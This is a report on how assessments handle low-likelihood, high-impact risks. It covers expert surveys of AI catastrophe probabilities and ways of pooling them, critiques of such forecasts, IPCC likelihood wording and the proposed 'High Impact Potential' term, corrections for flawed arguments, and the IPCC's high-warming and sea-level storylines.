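AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, AI Impacts asked in one version how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline.

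The Forecasting Research Institute had run a more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, describes two groups: specialists in various risks, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants exchanged arguments for months and could earn money by persuading others. But few changed their minds, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

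The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the panel, which then had 339 experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest results on catastrophe, from the panel's ninth round in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, under a slow and a rapid scenario for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

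*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated whichever of 24 risks fell within their expertise. A "catastrophic" outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, in each case by 2030.

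| Exercise | Who answered | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half of answers 0.25–12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts, assuming slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
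| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Experts on the risk in question | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from differences in the questions. The 21.5% in the last row concerns a far milder disaster than extinction; for comparison, Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions of catastrophe produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also report means, which a few high answers can pull up, and say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm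 if organisations and governments took no further measures. When experts assumed cost-effective measures, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts asked researchers about extreme outcomes in several ways, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The answer format can have a much larger effect. In a 2023 survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Specialists may be less sensitive to the format, but anyone who asks for a tail probability should try more than one.

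In 2022, the AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Selection could explain part of the gap, since 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments and to the precedent of intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones. The sceptics expected sweeping change to happen slowly.

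It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have a track record, but on shorter-term and more ordinary questions. AI researchers know the technology, but Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Superforecasters don't always give lower risk estimates than experts, either. In the 2026 round, their median estimate was a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

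The 2026 results also can't be combined into one overall probability without an estimate of the chance of rapid progress. The institute had trouble with that estimate. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would later pick each scenario as the best match, but at first presented their answers as the scenarios' probabilities. It revised the report after readers objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records.

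Individual researchers have volunteered much higher figures, three of which appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave extinction more than a 10% chance within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. All three are well informed, but alarming estimates attract more attention than dull ones, so an assessor shouldn't treat such quotations as a representative sample. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

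### Combining answers that disagree

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Nine say 0.1% and one says 20%. An assessor who wants a single number has at least three ways to get it:

- The median, the midpoint of the answers in order of size, is 0.1%.
- The mean is (9 × 0.1% + 20%) / 10 = 2.09%.
- The geometric mean of odds is about 0.17%. To find it, convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and convert the result back into a probability.

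In the example at the start of the report, the likely harm had an expected loss of 0.9 units and the unlikely one would cause a loss of 1,000. The unlikely harm's expected loss is 1 unit if we pool these estimates by their median, 1.7 by the geometric mean of odds and 20.9 by their mean. So the choice of pooling rule alone determines whether the unlikely harm's expected loss is about the same as the likely harm's or 23 times as large.

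The median doesn't reflect how high the minority's estimates are. Four of the ten experts could say 90% and the median would still be 0.1%. But one expert who misreads the question or exaggerates can't shift it much, which is an advantage in a large survey of strangers.

One expert can largely determine the mean. If nine experts put a risk at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 20%, the mean is 2.09%, and the tenth expert contributes 2 of those percentage points. If that expert had said 90%, the mean would be 9.09%. There is still a good argument for using the mean. If one of the ten is right and nobody can tell which, there is a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is 0.1% and a one-in-ten chance that it is 20%, so the overall probability is exactly the mean. Cooke's method also takes a mean, but weights the experts by their performance.

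The geometric mean of odds stays close to the majority, and would rise only to 0.25% if the lone expert said 90%. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a closely related technique, logarithmic pooling, for experts who have reviewed the same evidence, while warning that no technique is always best. For a yes-or-no event with equal weights, the two methods are identical. If new evidence arrives that everyone interprets in the same way, the pooled result is the same whether the experts update before the analyst pools their answers or the analyst updates the pooled figure. However, a single expert who says zero makes the result zero, whatever the other nine think. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament put the risk of AI extinction at exactly zero. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an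 essay that used the geometric mean of odds, defended it as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the simple mean.

When experts give whole distributions, analysts sometimes average their 5%, 50% and 95% values. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke show that this strongly favours the lowest densities, so an outcome that one expert considers very improbable gets little weight even if others take it seriously. When they tested this technique on the seed questions of 33 panels, its combined distributions failed the calibration test in 18.

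If readers will calculate an expected loss from a low-likelihood disaster, the mean is probably the best summary of the experts' probabilities, because the risk includes the chance that the minority is right. The assessor should also find out why the minority disagrees, since a lone expert who answers 20% may have spotted a mechanism the others missed or may have misread the question. Publishing every answer, as Kriegler and colleagues did, lets readers combine the answers differently.

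### The case against using the AI numbers

If none of the answers has a sound basis, averaging them better won't help. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that this is true of forecasts of human extinction from AI, and that these forecasts are "far too unreliable to be useful for policy".

Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for AI extinction, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A tested theory could take the place of records. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they can use physics to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts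 they have observed. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

The remaining evidence is the forecasters' track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little these help in judging skill at estimating tail probabilities. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. The other does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. They forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher, an evaluator would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. If both forecasters answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and the first figure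 would fall to roughly 100,000, which is still more resolved questions than anyone has about anything like AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The first scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the upper end of their range. They conclude that governments can't use such numbers to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who would bear them. They would reject limits on AI development and adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, a position they later extended in "AI as Normal Technology".

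One reader raised a strong objection beneath the essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI is "likely to increase" it. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a debate about legislation, but an assessment body that makes no recommendations has no reason to examine errors in only one direction.

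Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful to policy because they make forecasters accountable and complement scenario planning. The podcast Doom Debates made a more basic criticism, that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay misunderstands Bayesian probability, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and needs no series of similar events. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on probabilities that nobody can justify, and say they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events.

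The two sides are closer on short-range forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, and Narayanan co-wrote the founding report of the institute's expert panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* studied a group whose median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly right. Three-quarters of that group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their success with benchmarks is some reason to listen to them about the pace of progress, but it is much weaker evidence about the consequences, which depend on how AI systems, companies and governments would behave in a situation nobody has seen.

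Breaking a catastrophe into steps could give experts something more familiar to judge. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts each receive a model of how a harm would unfold and estimate its individual parameters, giving written reasons. They then discuss their disagreements and can revise their estimates, but don't have to agree. However, participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates require experts who know both AI development and the field relevant to the harm, and that such people are very rare.

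Lohn would still ask experts for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If a die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides, someone might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, going by the visible sides. But only one side in six definitely has a star, while as many as four in six could. Lohn calls the lower figure belief and the higher one plausibility. The gap between them is due to ignorance, and the single probability of one in three doesn't show that gap.

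Lohn shows that two groups could see the same evidence for an AI catastrophe and still give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. Suppose both assign 0.05% to evidence for it. The sceptics assign 49.95% to evidence against it and the rest to ignorance, while the concerned group assigns only 0.15% to evidence against it. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for by the total evidence on both sides, which gives 0.05/50 for the sceptics and 0.05/0.2 for the concerned group. The groups would then disagree about the evidence that AI is safe, which a survey asking only for a probability would not reveal. Lohn accepts that experts would find the extra questions about evidence as hard to answer accurately as the original one.

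## Wording a likelihood that nobody knows

When experts disagree about a probability or decline to give one, assessment authors still have to write something about likelihood. The IPCC's own term is a poor starting point. Its glossary definition covers probabilities that are "low or not well known", so readers who see "low-likelihood" can't tell whether experts judged the probability to be low or gave no estimate. The next sentence of the glossary entry adds to the confusion by calling both kinds "such low-likelihood outcomes".

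The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science uses "low-likelihood" both for outcomes judged improbable and for outcomes whose probability is unknown. It illustrates the term with values of climate sensitivity outside the "very likely" range, which have an assessed probability. But it also applies the term to its high-end sea-level storyline, which depends on ice-sheet processes too poorly understood for anyone to give a probability. A minister who takes "low" literally in the sea-level case will give the damage less weight, even though nobody has estimated how likely it is.

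### The proposal to drop "low likelihood"

In November 2025 the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, held a workshop in Paris on high-impact events and tipping points. The 73 participants included most of the people writing a new chapter on these subjects for the IPCC's seventh assessment. Participants reconsidered four glossary terms, including "tipping point", first in small groups and then in a drafting team that reported back to everyone.

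The WCRP and IPCC proceedings *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026) record a consensus against the term "low likelihood" because it gives "the wrong impression that IPCC assessed the likelihood" and found it low. The drafting team instead proposed "High Impact Potential" (HIP) events, defined as events "whose probability is not well known but whose impacts would be severely consequential" on a large scale. Slow changes such as permafrost thaw and sea-level rise also count as events.

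The team couldn't choose between "regional to global" and "large" for the scale of the impacts, though it wanted to exclude local disasters, which other chapters cover as extreme weather. It also debated "possible" and "plausible" before settling on "potential", which matches the IPCC's definition of risk and was meant not to imply any probability. One group had preferred "plausible" as more neutral, but the drafters thought the word weak in English. Participants suspected that "unknown likelihood" would also communicate badly, yet an early draft of a separate WCRP assessment of tipping points used "high-impact unknown-likelihood". The drafters put "high impact" first so that nobody would think "potential" described the impacts, but "High Impact Potential" is easy to read that way.

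A larger difficulty is that the new definition covers only unknown probabilities. Climate sensitivity above 5°C, which has an assessed and fairly low probability, would need another name. *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science* (Stocker, Belcher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the workshop and describes separate definitions for low and unknown likelihoods as a key recommendation, but the proceedings define only unknown likelihood. Another reason to avoid "low", according to Stocker and colleagues, is that an outcome that was once improbable may become more likely as the world warms.

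The new definition also assumes that experts know the impacts would be severe. That is often reasonable, but the WCRP's assessment team lists deep uncertainty about both the size and the likelihood of impacts among the common traits of tipping systems. Authors would need to say whether it is the size or the likelihood that they don't know.

The proposal doesn't bind the IPCC. According to its disclaimer, the proceedings reflect only the participants' views, and the IPCC did not review them. In June 2026 the IPCC posted the WCRP and IPCC report as "Supporting Material". The definition matches the one in the draft that the IPCC attached to its *Progress Reports* (2026) in March, and the alternatives for scale are still in brackets.

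There is no public evidence that the seventh assessment has adopted the new term. The new chapter's title, which governments agreed before the workshop, still contains "low-likelihood high-impact events". Experts reviewed the first draft of the physical science report between 10 August and 2 October (IPCC, 2026), and its authors met in Tanzania in November to work through the comments (Davies, *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*, 2026). The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until a report is finished, and there is no date for that because in October governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a publication timetable (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Even the WCRP's follow-up work has not taken up the name. *High Impact events and tipping dynamics*, a set of draft slides by Hegerl, Liddy and colleagues, uses only "high impact events".

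### What an author can write instead

Even if the category were renamed, writers would still have to decide how to describe a particular outcome. The table shows six possible wordings for the 1,000-unit harm introduced at the start of the report. The more likely harm in that example had an expected loss of 0.9 units.

| Wording | What the author claims | Expected loss a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
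| "At most 10%" | The evidence excludes a higher probability | 0 to 100 units |
| "At least 0.5%" | The evidence excludes a lower probability | 5 units or more |
| "Between 0.5% and 5%" | The evidence excludes anything outside the range | 5 to 50 units |
| "Cannot be ruled out" | The probability is above zero | Anything above 0 |
| "Low confidence" | The evidence is thin, or experts disagree | None |
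| "Not assessed" | The authors have no estimate to offer | None |

"At most 10%" is a substantial claim, though it sounds modest, because the author has to defend the upper bound. It means the same as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. It also gives little help to someone comparing the two harms, because the expected loss from the less likely harm could be anywhere from zero to more than a hundred times that of the likelier one. The lower bound matters most for that comparison, and "at least 0.5%" would settle it without any upper bound. Authors tend to look for upper bounds, perhaps because they are reassuring, but should look as hard for lower bounds.

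Authors who give a probability range should explain where its ends came from. If 0.5% and 5% are just the lowest and highest answers from a panel, the true probability could easily lie outside them, and the authors should call the range a spread of opinion. If they mean that the evidence rules out anything lower or higher, they need to give a reason for each end.

"Cannot be ruled out" commits the author to almost nothing, because it is true of an outcome whether its probability is 60% or one in a billion. The IPCC used nearly the same words in 2007 about sea level rises above the range in its table, and many readers still took the top of that range as a maximum. The phrase is more useful when authors also name the mechanism that worries them and the observation that would let them rule the outcome out.

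How readers interpret "low confidence" depends on the statement it qualifies. "Low confidence that the ice sheet will collapse" and "low confidence that the ice sheet will survive" can both describe the same thin evidence, but a hurried reader will find the first reassuring and the second alarming. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* recounts that the guidance for the IPCC's 2001 assessment tied confidence to probability, so that "very low confidence" meant 0–5% and "medium confidence" 33–67%. The 2010 guidance removed those numbers, but someone who learned the older scale could still mistake an admission of ignorance for a small probability.

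"Not assessed" is honest, but it could mean that the outcome was outside the authors' mandate, that they ran out of time, or that they examined the evidence and found no basis for a number. Only the last of these is a finding about the world, and the authors should word it as one: "We examined the published estimates and found that none supports a probability." (A remark that expert views vary, common in AI assessments, has a similar weakness unless the authors add how far apart the views are.)

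Authors can combine these wordings. For example, they could write, "We judge the probability to be at least 0.5%. We could not agree on an upper limit, because current models omit the process that would cause the collapse." This gives readers a usable lower bound and explains why there is no upper one. The IPCC's rule that authors need high confidence before stating a likelihood allows this, since they may be highly confident in a bound without being able to give a best estimate.

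### When the chance of a mistake exceeds the estimate

Sometimes an author has a precise and very small probability, and the difficulty is whether to believe it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

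A risk report normally supplies only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is again 1 in 1,000. The probability of catastrophe is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

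The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory of the planet's heat left out radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. A calculation error can be as simple as mixing up imperial and metric units, which is how NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

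Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. From this they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

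The argument had a gap. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe that it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. However, their corrected limit was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument isn't in itself evidence of danger, and the example shows how much the estimated risk depends on P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails.

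Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of catastrophe after a flaw is the hardest term to estimate. In their worked example, changing it from one in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the total to about two in a billion, only twice the published figure. The formula can't remove ignorance about a disaster, but an author can use it to identify which missing number matters.

For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They chose these numbers only as an illustration, but thought nobody had justified such a low figure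 and asked for further work by people from several disciplines.

They praised that collider's 2008 safety analysis, by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, for giving three successive arguments against a disaster caused by microscopic black holes. Any such black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should stay electrically charged, in which case natural ones made by cosmic rays would already have been trapped in the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail together only once in a million cases. Arguments that share an assumption give much less protection.

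According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis of the case, Mangano also spoke publicly of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No physicist can be that sure of having made no mistake. The figure reflects what current physics implies, but the probability that matters to the public depends almost entirely on the chance that the physics or its application is wrong.

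Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has very little room to fall. They also argue that their reasoning wouldn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but there is no plausible mechanism, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. Even if their own argument had only a 10% chance of being right, the estimate in the worked example would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

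Climate and AI assessments rarely contain probabilities as small as one in a billion, but the same correction can matter for the larger probabilities they do contain. Suppose a model gives the 1,000-unit harm a probability of 0.01%, so the expected loss is 0.1 units. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and a 10% chance of the harm in that case, the total probability rises to about 0.11% and the expected loss to 1.1 units, which is more than the expected loss from the likelier harm.

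Correcting for the chance that an analysis is wrong changes an estimate of several percent much less than a tiny one, and can raise or lower it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should judge warnings of disaster, notes that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". An author should also avoid making the correction twice. Forecasters who give their overall judgment may already have allowed for being wrong, but a model's output never includes the chance that the model is inadequate. The simplest solution is to state the condition in the sentence: "If current ice-sheet models are adequate, the probability is below 1%." The author can then add a judgment about the models.

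### How readers take the words

Careful wording helps only if readers understand it as intended. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report that contained terms such as "very likely" and "unlikely", and asked what probabilities the authors intended. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range inside the sentence. The volunteers' answers differed widely from the official meanings, even when they had the table, and varied with their existing views on climate change.

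Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the range next to the word, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)", brought their answers closer to the official meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. Authors can easily do this every time they use a likelihood term, and a table of definitions elsewhere in the report is no substitute.

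Readers interpret probability terms as closer to 50% than intended, so they overestimate the probability when a term is at the bottom of the scale. This weakens the concern that "unlikely" makes people dismiss a disaster, although someone can misjudge the probability and still ignore the risk. The experiments also tested only terms that had been assigned numerical probabilities. The Paris participants chose "High Impact Potential" in discussions among themselves, so it is still unknown how a minister or a journalist would understand it.

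Admitting ignorance may reduce readers' trust less than authors fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the statement recognised that the figures were less certain, but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and a numerical range reduced it little or not at all.

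This supports publishing a range when the evidence allows one. It gives weaker support for writing "nobody knows", because the experiments mostly concerned figures that someone had measured or estimated, such as the number of migrants. An unprecedented disaster may have no central figure to put a range around, so an author may only be able to describe the uncertainty in words, the format that reduced trust more in the experiments.

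The summary of the scientists' communication sessions in Paris lists "How likely are they to happen?" among the "big unanswered questions". It advises scientists to explain what they know and how they know it, then what is less certain, and to move quickly to the consequences, described in terms people can picture.

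## Building a storyline: high warming and high sea level in the IPCC's sixth report

Experts can often explain how a disaster would happen even when they can't agree on how likely it is. The IPCC did this for two outcomes in its 2021 report on climate science, the first part of its sixth assessment: global warming beyond the range it considers very likely, and a sea-level rise well above its main projection. The Summary for Policymakers gives numbers and a curve for the sea-level rise, but only a few sentences on the warming.

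### Where storylines come from

The storylines of 2000 were about emissions. The *Technical Summary* of the IPCC's 2021 report also used storylines for the physical climate. This idea owes a lot to the climate scientist Theodore Shepherd and colleagues, who set it out in *Storylines* (2018). The scientist works out what would drive the events and whether those drivers are plausible, instead of estimating a probability in advance.

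Shepherd and colleagues gave four arguments for using storylines. People respond to events more readily than to probability distributions. A decision-maker can start from a weak point, such as the height of a flood wall, and work backwards to the conditions that would overtop the wall. Scientists can hold an uncertain large-scale factor fixed, such as the path of the winds, and use detailed regional models to study what follows from it. Exploring the limits of what is plausible also guards against surprise and false precision.

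Storylines also avoid a problem with averages. If half the climate models project a wetter future for a region and half a drier one, the average shows little change, even though no model projects that. Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd (2017) sorted models by how strongly the tropics and the Arctic warmed relative to the globe, and by how the high-altitude winds circling the Arctic changed. For the same global warming, the Mediterranean lost much more winter rain in some storylines than in others. The difference was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming.

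A planner can test a design against a storyline, even though a storyline can't be used to calculate an expected loss. Suppose a higher sea wall costs an extra $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage if the storyline came true. The extra height is worth building if the storyline has more than a 1% chance, so the planner only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 1%, which is often much easier than estimating it.

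### Warming above the very likely range

The IPCC's starting point was climate sensitivity, which the IPCC judged likely to be 2.5–4.0°C and very likely to be 2.0–5.0°C. In the chapter on future global climate, the IPCC authors explain why earlier reports had concentrated on the likely range. Modelling centres contribute whatever models they have built, and nobody designs the collection to sample extremes. The share of models that show an outcome therefore doesn't measure its probability. The authors adopted Sutton's proposal to examine high-impact possibilities directly, and proceeded roughly as follows:

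1. They asked what would have to be true for sensitivity to exceed 5°C. Air pollution, or a temporary pattern of ocean temperatures, would have to have hidden a lot of past warming. Clouds would also have to amplify warming strongly, and reconstructions of ancient climates would have to be substantially wrong. The authors judged each of these unlikely or very unlikely, but could exclude none of them.
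2. They chose a level of global warming for 2081–2100, the upper end of the very likely range. In a low-emissions scenario called SSP1-2.6, this is 1.5°C above the 1995–2014 average, compared with a best estimate of 0.9°C. In SSP5-8.5, a scenario in which carbon dioxide emissions roughly double by 2050, it is 4.8°C, compared with 3.5°C.
3. They mapped that warming in two ways, by scaling up the average pattern from all the models and by averaging the five models whose global warming came closest to the chosen level.
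4. They averaged the models that warmed even more, to show a world above the very likely range.

If the average model shows 5°C of warming in a region under very high emissions, scaling gives a storyline value of 5 × 4.8/3.5, or about 6.9°C. This assumes that the regional pattern stays the same as the world gets hotter, which the authors say is hard to test at high levels of warming. Selecting models avoids this assumption but relies on very few models. The two methods agreed better under very high emissions than under low emissions.

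| | Low emissions | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of global warming by 2081–2100, since 1850–1900 | 1.8°C | 4.4°C |
| Upper end of the very likely range, since 1850–1900 | 2.4°C | 5.7°C |
| Regional warming at that upper end, since 1995–2014 | 2–3°C over much of Eurasia and North America, more than 4°C over the Arctic | More than 6°C over Amazonia and most land outside the tropics, more than 10°C over large parts of the Arctic |
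| Regional warming in models above the range, since 1995–2014 | More than 3°C over land in the northern middle and high latitudes, more than 6°C in the Arctic | More than 8°C over parts of Amazonia, more than 6°C over most other tropical land |

The low-emissions column may matter more to governments, because they could meet their climate targets and still need defences against a much hotter world. According to the IPCC, even if the world kept to a carbon budget that would probably limit warming to 2°C, warming in this storyline would reach 2.5°C or more.

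The rainfall maps cover only very high emissions. At the upper end of the range, changes in annual rainfall are 30–40% larger than in the best estimate. Rainfall increases by more than 30% in many regions north of 50°N and in parts of the tropics. Around the Mediterranean and in other parts of the subtropics, it falls by more than 30% in some seasons. The maps don't show how much individual models disagree, even on whether parts of Australia, India and West Africa get wetter or drier.

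The IPCC report also maps a high and a low rainfall estimate for each location separately. It warns that these maps don't show a possible world, because neighbouring points come from different models. The storyline maps are more coherent, but they don't show the worst drought or flood that a particular place could face, so a water authority would need a regional storyline as well.

The part of the storyline above the very likely range relies on few independent models. Under very high emissions, the IPCC averaged five models, but three are closely related British models and the other two are versions of one Canadian model. These models also tend to overestimate the warming that has already happened, although some reproduce several aspects of today's climate well. They are therefore better evidence of what a very hot world would look like than of how likely it is.

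Unlike Shepherd's storylines, this one has a probability. The authors derived it from an assessed range, so they could call warming above that range "extremely unlikely", which means a chance below 5% for a given emissions scenario. A planner can use 5% as an upper bound on that chance.

### A higher sea

The sea-level chapter had no such bound. Its main projection included only processes that could be projected with at least medium confidence, and a separate storyline covered the rest. According to the IPCC, the main uncertainty is when a very high sea level will arrive. In every scenario, the sea will eventually rise past the top of the main range for 2100, though this could take centuries or millennia.

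Two Antarctic processes could bring high sea levels sooner. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on bedrock below sea level that slopes downwards inland. As a glacier retreats down this slope, its edge stands in deeper water and becomes thicker, so ice flows out faster and the retreat continues. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. The second process, marine ice cliff instability, is much more contested. If a floating ice shelf disintegrates and leaves a tall enough cliff, the cliff may collapse under its own weight and expose another behind it. The evidence that this could become a runaway process comes mainly from one Antarctic model, developed by Robert DeConto and David Pollard.

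In the storyline, the world warms strongly, and meltwater forces open cracks in the Antarctic ice shelves while warmer ocean water melts them from below. The shelves of the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers break up this century, and the glaciers behind them start to retreat unstably. In Greenland, summer weather systems stall more often and bring more seasons like 2019, when the ice sheet lost over 500 billion tonnes. Algae and meltwater darken the ice, so it absorbs more sunlight. The same warming drives all of these processes, so they are likely to occur together. A very high sea level could result from one or two of the Antarctic processes at their plausible maximum, or from several processes at moderate strength.

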